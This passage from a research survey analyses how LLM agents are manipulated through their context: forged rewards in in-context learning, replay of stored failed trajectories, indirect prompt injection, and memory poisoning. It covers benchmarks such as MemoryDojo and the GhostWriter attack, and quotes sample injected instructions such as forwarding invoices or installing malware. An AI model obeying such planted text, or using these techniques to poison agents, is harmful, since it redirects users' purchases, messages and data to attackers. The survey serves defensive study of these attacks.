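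| Rewards in the memory | Lowest-reward program | Highest-reward program |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| Random | 0.417 | 0.153 |
| Flipped for this program only | 0.474 | 0.146 |
| Flipped for all ten | 0.494 | 0.151 |

In Kwon and colleagues' main comparison, the largest change from adding a reward was 0.058, which occurred when the worst program received a false high score. This is about 14% of 0.416, so they conclude that the trajectory's presence matters far more than its reward.

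The 14% is measured from a memory with no rewards, whereas an attacker usually starts from a memory with true ones. Changing the worst program's reward from true to false raises its value from 0.360 to 0.474, an increase of 0.114, or 27% of the presence effect. Flipping all ten rewards brings this to 32%. Presence is still three to four times as strong as a false score, but not seven times, as the 14% implies. As one would expect of a learner, the worst program's value is lowest with true rewards, higher with random or absent ones, and highest with flipped ones. Kwon and colleagues agree that the model reads the reward and responds in the right direction.

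### Replay in the programs the model writes

These values are probabilities. To see what the model writes, Kwon and colleagues sampled 500 programs per condition and counted how many were replays, meaning they had the same code structure as a program in the memory. The table gives the replay rates for the worst and best programs. The memory included true rewards in every row except the first two and the one for zero rewards.

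| What the model receives | Worst program | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| The problem, with no memory | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten programs without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten programs with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same programs, all with a reward of 0 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| An added instruction to try something different | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| The target program placed first | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| The target program placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |
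| Five extra copies of the target program | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| A short written thought before the answer | 1.3% | 5.7% |

Even without a memory, 16.3% of the model's programs matched one of the ten, because the model had written those ten earlier. The match rate rose to 34.3% when the model was shown the programs without rewards, and to 30.5% when it was shown them with true rewards. Marking every attempt as a failure lowered the rate only to about 27%, and explicitly telling the model not to imitate repeated failures left it at about 30%.

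With 500 programs per condition, a rate of 2.5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the worst program's rise from 0.7% to 2.5% is probably real. An accurate low score evidently does not cancel the effect of showing a bad program. The program's reward shifts the rate by about half a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

Position had a much larger effect on the best program. Moving it to the end of the memory, with its text and reward unchanged, raised its replay rate from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% in a fuller table in the paper's appendix). Repeating it raised the rate further. Neither change had much effect on the worst program's replay rate, but placing that program last raised its probability from 0.360 to 0.466, about as much as falsifying its reward did. So the conclusion that position matters more than reward holds for good programs but not clearly for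 bad ones.

Kwon and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry. The model may often be able to identify a wrong program from the problem itself, whatever the program's position or score. The last row of the table is consistent with this, since the model replayed the best program more often and the worst one less often when it wrote a short thought first.

### Scrambled, spliced and off-task trajectories

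Kwon and colleagues also changed the trajectories themselves. They shuffled the middle of each one, spliced pieces of different trajectories together, or inserted a random token that broke the code. For comparison, they filled the memory with attempts at another task or with random actions. The table gives the average rewards, again for Qwen-3.5-9B. ScienceWorld averages can be negative because a serious mistake loses up to 100 points.

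| Contents of the memory | MBPP | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the model made without memory | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from an earlier ICRL run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The ICRL attempts, shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The ICRL attempts, spliced | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The ICRL attempts, with a random token inserted | 0.242 | not tested |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random actions or code tokens | 0.102 | −68.2 |

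Corrupted attempts were about as useful as intact ones. Kwon and colleagues infer that the model depends on a trajectory's surface form and relevance to the task, and hardly at all on whether its steps make sense.

The coding results also show that the model does not copy programs exactly. Most of the spliced programs could not run, and the inserted token was meant to cause a syntax error. Exact copies would have failed the unit tests, but the model's average reward stayed the same. The model presumably reused an approach or some useful function names and wrote working code around them. An attacker who only damages the text of a stored program may therefore achieve nothing.

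The ScienceWorld results are harder to interpret because the table doesn't include a no-memory baseline. The model did about as well with attempts at a different task in its context (−43.0) as with its own history (−42.2). If its history wasn't helping, there was no benefit for shuffling to remove. On MBPP, attempts at a different task halved the average reward, but without a baseline it isn't clear whether relevant attempts helped or irrelevant ones did harm.

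### Wrong drafts and larger models

Mistaken reasoning seems harder to escape than a broken line of code, which Qwen-3.5-9B could repair. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new answer. The incorrect solutions came from a small group of open models, so most of the models tested were often reading another model's work. This is closer to what an attacker would do than the replay tests by Kwon and colleagues, which used only the model's own attempts.

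Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B, the worst affected, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on a set of problems from 2024 when its prompt contained one incorrect solution. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same set, and from 87.5% to 81.7% on a set from 2025. The sets contain only 10 and 13 problems, each answered 16 times, so the exact figures for GPT-5 are uncertain. But the strongest models clearly lost less than the others.

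To see whether the models were following the incorrect reasoning, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and measured the distance between two solutions by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. When the prompt included an incorrect solution, the models wrote solutions closer to it than those they had written without it. Even when the prompt labelled that solution as incorrect, the models' solutions were still closer to it, and accuracy still dropped on most benchmarks. Some models recovered when they identified the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy even then.

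GPT-OSS-20B also got worse when it repeatedly revised its own previous answer, whereas Kwon and colleagues found that memory improved performance. A difference in the prompts may explain this. Kwon and colleagues' prompts could hold ten attempts of varying quality, while each GPT-OSS-20B revision started from a single answer that might be wrong. Cheng and colleagues also found that correct solutions in the prompt generally improved performance. Both sets of results fit a model that follows the examples it is shown and does better when they are good.

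The tendency to copy may weaken as models get larger. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested language models on bandits with ten arms. Gemma2 2B, which has two billion parameters, gave a higher probability to an action the more often it appeared in the context, even if its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter version mostly did not do this. Instead, it explored too little and favoured the action with the highest reward among the few it had tried, so it was clearly using the rewards.

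Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited range of models. The open models had between four and nine billion parameters, the others were mid-range commercial models, and none was known to have more than 100 billion. They measured replay only on Qwen-3.5-9B. None of the models was trained for ICRL, and Kwon and colleagues expect that models with such training might behave differently. Their evidence therefore doesn't conflict with the results of the reward attacks on DPT.

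The tasks may also have made rewards look less important than they are elsewhere. A coding model can read the problem and judge whether a program is likely to work, so a score adds little. On a bandit task, rewards are the model's only way to compare the arms, and other studies report that language models learn from rewards in context. The form of the reward also seems to matter. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with four verdicts from "failure" to "success", flipping the verdicts lowered performance, whereas flipping the numbers had not.

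### Planting behaviour, and living with failed examples

These results suggest that an attacker would do better to plant behaviour than to change scores. A planted trajectory should look like a genuine attempt at the victim's task, since random actions and attempts at other tasks were not useful to the model as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) similarly found that agents follow a stored record more closely when its task resembles the current one. Placing the trajectory last or repeating it should also help, but the replay rates suggest that this works mainly for behaviour that looks competent. An attacker might therefore do best with a trajectory that solves the task but includes a harmful action. Kwon and colleagues did not test such trajectories, though other researchers have planted misleading experiences in agent memories.

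False scores can still do harm when a filter selects trajectories by reward. In a separate test on the two coding benchmarks, Kwon and colleagues filled the prompt with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring attempts in the memory, and the highest-scoring ones gave better results. A filter that selected worse attempts because of false scores would therefore probably lower the model's performance.

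A defender can't rely on a low score to make a bad example harmless. Agent designers often keep failed attempts in memory so that the agent will try something else, but if those attempts are stored as raw trajectories, the model may repeat them instead. Removing failed attempts from the prompt is safer than labelling them as failures.

Replacing raw trajectories with written reflections, as Reflexion does, also reduced copying. The share of programs that matched one in the memory fell to about 12%, below the 16.3% without memory. Showing reflections and programs together gave 18%. On ScienceWorld, reflections performed about as well as raw trajectories with true rewards, so reducing copying need not hurt performance. But *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a faulty summary shapes the agent's next trajectories, and the system then repeats the fault when it summarizes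 them.

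## The third account: text in the context is obeyed as an instruction

A language model that follows instructions receives its operator's rules, its user's request and the web page it has just opened as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence on the web page can work as a command. Security researchers have studied this weakness since 2023, mostly without reference to reinforcement learning. The attacker they consider writes instructions for the agent, rather than falsifying evidence about which actions earn reward or supplying an example to copy.

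### Commands and data in one sequence

Most software keeps commands and data apart. A well-written database program sends the query and the customer's details separately, so a database command entered as a surname is not run. Chat models receive markers that show who wrote each part of the input, but the same network processes all of it. Whether the model treats a passage as a command depends on its training, not on a rule the software enforces.

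*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a model that obeys text in its context can also retrieve documents. In previously known prompt injection attacks, the user typed the malicious text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that someone else's model is likely to read, such as a web page or an email. The paper compares processing such content to running a stranger's program.

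They built a chat application, mainly on GPT-4, with simulated tools for search, email and contacts. To test Microsoft's Bing Chat as well, they hid text in the comments of a web page that the model could read through the browser's side panel. The planted instructions steered the model, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat blocked some text when a user typed it, but not when the model read the same text on a page. One injection told the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, and the model came up with its own small talk to do so.

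These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they include no success rates and so provide little evidence of how often it succeeds. In one of them, instructions hidden in a code package could influence GitHub Copilot's suggestions, but much less so inside larger applications.

Another demonstration gave the GPT-4 application a simple memory. The injected text made the model store part of the attack there. After a reset the model behaved normally, until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory and the instruction took effect again. (The test instruction only made it talk like a pirate.)

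### Following one poisoned tool result

*MemoryDojo*, a benchmark from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, measures how often an instruction survives in this way. Its motivating example is an email containing a misstated user preference and a request for the agent to forward outgoing invoices to an extra address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the false preference and apply it to every later invoice.

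Each run starts with a single corruption. The attacker appends text once to one tool result, normally in the first session, and does nothing more. Every later session starts with a fresh context window, so the text can reach the agent again only through memory. Four measures follow it from there to the agent's actions:

- **Insertion success** is the share of runs in which the memory contains the poison after that session, whether word for word, reworded or in part.
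- **Retrieval success** is the share of later sessions in which the retrieved records contain it.
- **Behavioural reach** is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the objective in at least one later session.
- **Task-level reach** is the share of all later sessions in which it does so.

The benchmark also reports how often the agent carries out the objective when the poison is in its retrieved records. Call this the compliance rate. In the published results

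$$\text{task-level reach} = \text{retrieval success} \times \text{compliance rate},$$

so a memory system can limit the damage by failing to retrieve the poison, and a model can limit it by ignoring what it retrieves.

The 155 trajectories use 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark for prompt injection. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. In 93 trajectories all the tasks come from one domain, and 31 mix the four. The other 31 repeat the mixed sequences, each with about 48 sessions of old conversations loaded into the memory first. Trajectories have between 3 and 60 task sessions. The attacker has one objective in each domain, such as transferring $10 to a particular account or recommending a particular hotel.

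The five memory systems store different things. A-MEM keeps each session as a note and links it to related notes. Graphiti turns sessions into a graph of entities and relations. Letta keeps a small core memory that the agent always sees, plus searchable archives. Mem0 extracts facts, and Memora stores facts with links back to the full episodes.

### Results by memory system

The table gives percentages for the single-domain trajectories with GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, as the agent. The first figure in each cell is for a plain version of the poison, and the second is for a version optimised against that memory system.

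| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Compliance | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 → 97.9 | 89.8 → 93.4 | 23.4 → 47.1 | 21.0 → 44.0 | 45.7 → 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 → 100 | 33.4 → 30.6 | 23.2 → 30.4 | 7.8 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 → 95.7 | 64.9 → 72.2 | 23.6 → 64.1 | 15.3 → 46.3 | 16.7 → 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 → 77.4 | 56.7 → 71.7 | 13.9 → 29.3 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 14.5 → 39.8 |
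| Memora | 97.9 → 98.9 | 86.2 → 92.8 | 23.7 → 32.1 | 20.4 → 29.8 | 38.7 → 66.7 |

Four of the five systems stored the poison almost every time. Mem0 stored it less often, perhaps because its fact extraction sometimes drops the instruction. The systems differed more in what they retrieved. Graphiti can store the poisoned text exactly and still return only relation facts that omit it, whereas Memora can retrieve a harmless fact and then follow its link to the poisoned episode.

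Letta's two reach figures are unusually close. With the plain poison, the agent carried out the objective in 16.7% of runs and in 15.3% of all later sessions, so in the affected runs it must have done so in nearly every later session. Presumably the instruction had entered the core memory in those runs, since the agent sees core memory in every session.

A second model optimised the poison by rewriting it in rounds. It received the attacker's objective, a description of the memory system and feedback on whether earlier versions had not been saved to memory, had not been retrieved, or had been retrieved but ignored. These rounds used separate synthetic tasks with differently named tools. The PipePoison attack in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) also optimises for writing, retrieval and use together.

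*MemoryDojo* reports that optimisation raised task-level reach by approximately 2% to 31%. These are percentage points, from 1.6 for Graphiti to 31.0 for Letta. Letta's figure tripled, while Graphiti's rose by a fifth. Graphiti's behavioural reach rose from 23 to 28 of 93 runs, which could easily be chance, so it is doubtful that optimisation helped against Graphiti at all.

For A-MEM and Letta, most of the gain came from compliance. New wording raised Letta's compliance rate from 23.6% to 64.1%, though the objective was the same and retrieval changed little. This is good evidence that the model responds to the text as language, since there are no rewards to learn from here and, at the outset, no example of the behaviour to copy.

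The optimised text often did little when the agent first read it. With Graphiti, the agent carried out the objective in 4.3% of runs during the poisoned session and in 30.1% later. With Mem0, the figures were 9.7% and 39.8%. A test that stops after the first session would miss most of these attacks. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher's account of 2,614 simulated attacks in Homeland Security Newswire, similarly reports that step-by-step checks could not distinguish some attacks from normal behaviour until their effects appeared in later interactions.

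### Poison that stays and poison that spreads

Poison persists when the memory system retrieves an entry that it wrote in the poisoned session. It propagates when the system retrieves poison from an entry that it wrote or changed later. For example, an agent may obey the instruction, and the memory system then records what the agent did. *MemoryDojo* leaves retrieved records out of what it writes back, so the spread is not just the system recopying its old entries.

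Among sessions that retrieved any poison, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one propagated entry with the plain poison, and 37% to 63% did with the optimised poison, depending on the memory system. Deleting the original entries would therefore have left poison in the context in many of these sessions.

Propagation also makes it harder to tell whether an agent is obeying an instruction or copying its own past behaviour. Once an agent has sent the attacker's email, its memory may hold a trajectory of doing so, and a model that tends to repeat its past behaviour could send the email again without the instruction. The benchmark's developers suggest that several poisoned entries make the instruction look like established practice. Compliance rose with propagation, but the results do not separate the effect of extra copies from that of better wording.

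### When the model ignores the instruction

With the plain poison, agents ignored the retrieved instruction more than three-quarters of the time, and even more often when it was unrelated to the task. In the mixed trajectories, A-MEM's compliance rate was 27.3% on tasks in the instruction's own domain and 5.4% on the others, while Letta's was 65.9% and 11.6%. Retrieval fell much less, from 57.8% to 55.0% for Letta. The agents therefore don't obey every command in their context. Compliance seems to depend on whether the instruction fits the task, and attackers succeed by making the instruction relevant to it.

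A full memory also offers some protection. When the poison was inserted halfway through the single-domain trajectories, after the memory had stored earlier sessions, Letta's task-level reach fell from 46.3% to 6.7%, although Mem0's rose slightly. When the memory had been loaded with old conversations, task-level reach in the mixed trajectories was at most 5.3% for any system, and Letta's fell from 14.3% to zero. But with Memora the agent still carried out the objective at least once in 45% of runs, so a low rate per task can still mean that many users suffer at least one attack.

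The same optimised texts worked on other models, to very different degrees. The table gives task-level reach in percent on the single-domain trajectories.

| Memory system | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 33.9 |
| Graphiti | 9.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Letta | 46.3 | 4.9 | 35.3 | 15.1 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
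| Memora | 29.8 | 48.7 | 38.8 | 31.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini was much easier to hijack within the poisoned session, where it carried out the objective in 48% to 72% of runs, compared with 4% to 26% for Luna. Yet the attack affected later sessions less than it did with Luna on every system except Memora. A model's resistance to an instruction in a fresh tool result seems partly separate from its resistance to the same instruction in memory. The set-up may explain some of the difference, though, because the optimiser had tuned the texts against Luna, and the experiment changed the agent's model and the memory system's model at the same time.

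### False facts that arrive by email

An attacker may not need to give an order. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter on office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. In the paper's main example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

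The attacker cannot access the memory or influence the user's requests, so he picks a likely request in advance, such as sending a client an email. He then rewrites his message until it closely resembles ordinary business emails on the same topic. He measures the resemblance with a public language tool, which doesn't have to be the one the agent uses for retrieval. A closer match to the topic makes the memory system more likely to retrieve the message when the user makes the request.

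Torres and colleagues ran 16 scenarios five times each on five memory designs and four models. Each memory already held five simulated working days of emails and meetings. The agents stored the poison about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time on average. The lowest rate of changed behaviour was 28%, for ExpeL with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. ExpeL stores records of successful actions, while most of the other designs store facts. Torres and colleagues think ExpeL gives a retrieved record less authority because it treats the record as an example.

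The 60% is not comparable with *MemoryDojo*'s task-level reach, because GhostWriter's test uses one later request that the attacker chose to match the poison, while *MemoryDojo* counts every later task in the run.

Another test by Torres and colleagues shows the importance of that match. They gave the same agents a standard injected command from AgentDojo. The agents stored it about as often as the GhostWriter messages, but it changed their later behaviour in at most 16.7% of cases, largely because the memory systems seldom retrieved it. Its immediate effect was close to zero on most of the agents but highest, at 92%, on ExpeL, the memory design that had best resisted GhostWriter. Torres and colleagues attribute this last result to the command's authoritative tone, but they did not test that explanation separately.

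Each message had a directive version, which gave explicit instructions, and a descriptive version, which stated a false fact or made a polite request. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to look for injections, caught 85% of the directive messages and 6% of the descriptive ones. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, caught no messages of either kind. The directive messages worked much better for one purpose, getting an agent to exceed limits its user had set, such as never sending an email without review.

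The false address does not fit the idea of obedience very well. The agent correctly follows its real user's instruction but relies on false information. As with a hidden command, the agent gives a stranger's text more authority than the source deserves. Because the descriptive messages include polite requests as well as plain falsehoods, the 6% does not measure how well a detector would do on falsehoods alone. Attacks such as MemoryGraft plant false records of experience that contain no request at all.

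### Attempts on real assistants

Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic and found 50 different promotional prompts, from 31 companies, written to influence an AI assistant's memory. Many were behind a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. The button opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contained instructions to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and free tools for making such buttons were available.

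Microsoft counted only attempts to poison memories. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the company could no longer reproduce behaviour reported in Copilot. The route also differs from the one Greshake and colleagues described. The user's click puts the text in their own input field, so even an assistant that perfectly separated its user's commands from outside content would have reason to obey it. The cases are good evidence that people try to poison memories for gain, but weaker evidence that models confuse data with commands.

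Criminals have targeted coding agents, which look for instruction files in the folders where they work. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that a security firm found such a file in a customer's Downloads folder, with instructions to install malware and send out login tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and that it reproduced the behaviour on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that involved more than 34 malicious software packages and planted altered instruction files. Such a file works much like a poisoned memory because it stays on disk and can enter the context again in a later session.

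It is unclear how common any of this is. A threat-intelligence specialist quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* says that it is still mainly security researchers who demonstrate memory poisoning, and that attackers do not yet use it widely. That is compatible with Microsoft's findings if most current activity is advertising.

### A planted order and a forged score

Injection and reward poisoning both change a frozen policy's actions through its context, but they differ in almost every practical respect.

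| | Indirect prompt injection | Reward poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Text that the agent will read, such as a review or an email | The recorded rewards of some actions |
| Content of the item | A command or request, sometimes presented as a fact | A number or verdict that may look quite ordinary |
| Items needed | Often one | Usually several, and more as true rewards accumulate |
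| Ability it exploits | Following instructions and trusting what it reads | Inferring from rewards which action is best |
| Duration | As long as the text or its descendants can return to the context | Until true rewards outweigh the false ones or the entries drop out; longer if the agent stops exploring |
| What a detector could look for | Commands in content that has no authority to give them; actions that the user's request did not call for | Rewards that are implausible for the task, or that disagree with an independent measurement |

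Suppose a shopping agent is choosing between two sellers, X and Y. Buyers have rated Y 4.3 stars on average. X has 20 genuine ratings, which average 3.5.

Suppose someone hides the instruction "always buy from X" in a review. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists an injected review as a threat even to a program that only summarises reviews. If the agent obeys the instruction, one review is enough to make it buy from X, whether X has 20 genuine ratings or 20,000. If the memory system then stores the instruction as the user's preference, the agent may also buy from X in later sessions, for products unrelated to the review.

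Now suppose the attacker forges five-star ratings for X instead. These are other buyers' rewards, not the agent's own, but an agent can learn from them in the same way. If the agent compares averages, the attacker needs 23 forgeries to lift X above 4.3, or 229 if X has 200 genuine ratings. After the 23 forgeries, a single honest four-star rating would put X behind Y again. Real agents may not calculate averages, but ratings do influence them. In ABxLab, a test described in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), changes to ratings, prices, product order and short persuasive texts caused large and predictable shifts in what several agents chose.

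If the user wants the best-rated seller, both attacks end in the same purchase. If the user instead asks for the cheapest offer and X is not the cheapest, forged ratings should have little effect, because a high rating is no evidence of a low price. The planted instruction still leads to X if the agent obeys it.

A detector can find a command in a review, at least when the wording is blunt. But it can't recognize a single forged rating on its own, so it has to examine many ratings together, for instance by looking at when they arrived and which accounts left them. Reading the accompanying text may not help, since *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can distinguish fake product reviews from genuine ones.

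Some manipulation falls between an order and a forged score. In a shopping task from *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, the agent was supposed to be frugal. The attackers added sales arguments, such as a claim that premium shirts last longer, to the search results and product pages. The agent bought a shirt for $49.99 when the cheapest cost $13.71. The attackers hadn't ordered the purchase or falsified a rating, but their arguments overrode what the user wanted, as an obeyed order would.

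An injection can also produce the forged scores. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests a scenario in which a user asks an agent to review a product based on recent comments. One comment contains an instruction disguised as a safety alert, and the attack succeeds if the agent posts a negative review with false claims about hazards. To any agent that later reads the page, that review would appear to be a bad rating from another customer and would contain no command.

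## Does a false reward or verdict change what a language model does?

False rewards should make a language model do worse if it learns from the rewards in its context, but they should matter little if it mostly copies earlier attempts. Kwon and colleagues found that they mattered little on coding and science tasks. Two earlier studies report large gains from reward in language models with no special training for in-context reinforcement learning. But one also uses rewards to choose what the model reads, and the other also tells the model when to explore, so the size of the gains doesn't show how much a false reward would matter.

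### Right and wrong answers among 77 labels

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turned text classification into a bandit problem in which the best arm depends on the query. In the Banking77 dataset, for example, the model reads a bank customer's message and must name which of 77 things the customer wants. The prompt doesn't list the labels. After answering, the model gets feedback on whether it was right, but doesn't see the right answer. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and each worked through 5,000 or 10,000 queries per dataset.

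When Monea and colleagues put every past answer and its verdict into the prompt, Llama's accuracy on Banking77 fell from 17.2% to 10.4%, and Qwen's accuracy on a dataset with 50 question types fell from 14.6% to 1.4%. They attribute the drops to the answers marked wrong. When they removed those answers and made the model's output more random, so that it tried more labels, Llama reached 64.8% on Banking77.

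Their other method, Stochastic, also keeps only the answers marked right, but includes each one in a given prompt with 10% probability. This changes the prompt from query to query, which varies the model's answers enough for it to explore. With this method, Llama's accuracy rose from 17.2% to 66.0% and Qwen's from 6.2% to 72.2%. Accuracy was about 85% with prompts full of correct examples that the model did not have to find itself.

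These gains depend on the verdicts, which separate the right answers from the wrong ones. But the model does not have to read the verdicts. Every answer in its prompt is right, so it could ignore them and copy the answers. Monea and colleagues come close to making this point when they say that once the system explores and drops the failures, the model can improve through its ordinary ability to learn from examples.

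Leaving the wrong answers in the context is a better test of whether the model uses the verdicts. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent after 10,000 queries, with past answers sampled at random throughout. CLINC150 is a similar dataset with 150 labels.

| Past answers in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Right answers only | 66.0 | 81.4 |
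| All answers, true verdicts | 45.8 | 58.2 |
| All answers, 10% of verdicts inverted | 39.4 | 58.6 |
| All answers, no verdicts | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| All answers, all verdicts inverted | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 21.4 | 20.8 |

Inverting every verdict lowered the final accuracy by 17.6 points on one dataset and 13.4 on the other, so false verdicts can hurt an ordinary language model. Part of the gap may come from the recorded answers rather than the verdicts, though, because a model that does better also collects more right answers to learn from.

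Llama finished 11 and 20 points above its starting accuracy even when every verdict was inverted. Monea and colleagues call the gains without true rewards negligible, which is fair for the version without random sampling but not for these figures. Inverted verdicts were roughly as good as no verdicts. If the model had followed them, it would have imitated its wrong answers and avoided its right ones, and its accuracy should have fallen below where it started. The inverted verdicts seem to have deprived the model of information without steering it toward wrong answers.

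A record without verdicts probably helps because it shows the model some of the label names, which the prompt otherwise leaves out. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes, such a record gave no improvement. Llama still learned the codes when the prompt contained only right answers. Its accuracy rose from 3.0% to 83.8% on a dataset with six labels, and from 0.8% to 27.6% on CLINC150 with the more random output. With all answers and true verdicts, but no random sampling, its accuracy stayed below 9% on all five datasets.

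Adding wrong answers to the right ones lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on both datasets, even though each wrong answer was correctly marked as wrong. One would expect the wrong answers to teach the model little, since "wrong" rules out only one of 150 labels while "right" identifies the correct one, but not to reduce its accuracy. The drop looks more like a result of the copying that Kwon and colleagues describe than of learning from mistakes.

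### False verdicts that decide what stays in the record

When a filter keeps only answers marked correct, a wrong answer marked correct enters the prompt as an example to follow, and a correct answer marked wrong is left out.

The damage depends on how good the model already is. Suppose it answers correctly with probability $p$, and each verdict is inverted with probability $\varepsilon$. The share of wrong answers among those the filter keeps is

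$$\frac{(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{p\,(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon}.$$

With an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 35% of the stored examples would be wrong at Llama's starting accuracy of 17.2% on Banking77, and about 5% at its final accuracy of 66%. The same error rate does far more harm at the beginning, when there are also few stored examples and each has more influence. An attacker who could choose which verdicts to falsify would do even more harm by repeatedly approving the same wrong label.

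This is a calculation rather than an experimental result. Monea and colleagues report results with 10% noise only for prompts that contained both right and wrong answers. In this unfiltered system, the noise lowered accuracy by about 6 points on Banking77 and had no measurable effect on CLINC150, so the system was fairly robust to occasional errors. The filtered system has much higher accuracy to begin with but might lose more of it.

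### Scores beside each step

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) keep failed attempts in the prompt and still find large gains. The model sees as many of its earlier attempts as fit in the context, each with a numerical reward. To make the model explore, the prompt alternates between asking for a response completely different from all earlier ones and asking for one that will earn a higher reward. In another version, the model chooses which of the two to do.

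On the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 scored each of its own steps from 0 to 3. Over 50 attempts, it solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% for independent attempts and 44% for Reflexion. On ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini's best score on each task averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 75 for independent attempts. Qwen3-32B solved 46.7% of the problems from a US school mathematics competition, up from 22.5%.

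Song and colleagues checked whether the rewards were responsible by setting them all to 0, and performance dropped. It also dropped when they removed the rewards and only asked for different responses. These two tests differ because a reward of 0 on the Game of 24 scale means that the remaining numbers cannot make 24, so setting every reward to 0 also labelled good steps as hopeless. The researchers did not test how well the model performed with inverted or random rewards, which are the closest equivalents of an attack.

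To test whether Qwen3-32B registers rewards, researchers gave it five earlier pieces of writing, each with a random reward of 1 or 10. They then measured its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much it draws on each earlier token. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to a text varied with its reward; about 102 would be expected by chance. Slightly more of these heads favoured the low-reward texts than the high-reward ones. The reward evidently affects attention in much of the network, but the test did not measure whether it changes what the model writes next.

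Better evidence comes from a task that the model could hardly solve from memory. GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers, published after its training data ended, from their titles alone. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that its version recovered. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 and Reflexion scored 0.46, but the model with rewards in its context reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. Longer texts tend to score higher on this kind of measure, so some of the gain could come from writing more. Writing more would still be a response to the reward, though a less impressive one than working out what the paper said.

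Both groups used ScienceWorld, but their prompts presented rewards differently. Kwon and colleagues told the model the total return of each episode, whereas Song and colleagues put a reward beside each action. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a single command to focus on some water earned 66 of the attempt's 71 points. A model can learn more from that reward than from a total of 71 at the end of a long list of commands. A false reward beside a single action might therefore mislead it more than a false total. Neither group tested this, and the two studies also used different models.

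### Criticism that argues

Feedback in words can include reasons as well as a verdict. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a model answer questions and another criticise the answers. The first copy could then revise, but it was told to assess the feedback critically and to change its answer only when there was good reason.

In the mildest version, the judge always disagreed but gave no reasons. One such remark lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 96.5% to 76.0%. GPT-4o must therefore have abandoned at least 21% of its correct answers, and more if it also corrected some wrong ones. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell only from 98% to 93%.

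Invented evidence made the judge more persuasive. Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy dropped by about 6 points when the judge simply disagreed, but on the same questions it dropped from 89.6% to 68.0% when the judge cited made-up studies and statistics in a scholarly tone. Reasoning models also lost accuracy under such criticism, but less than other models did.

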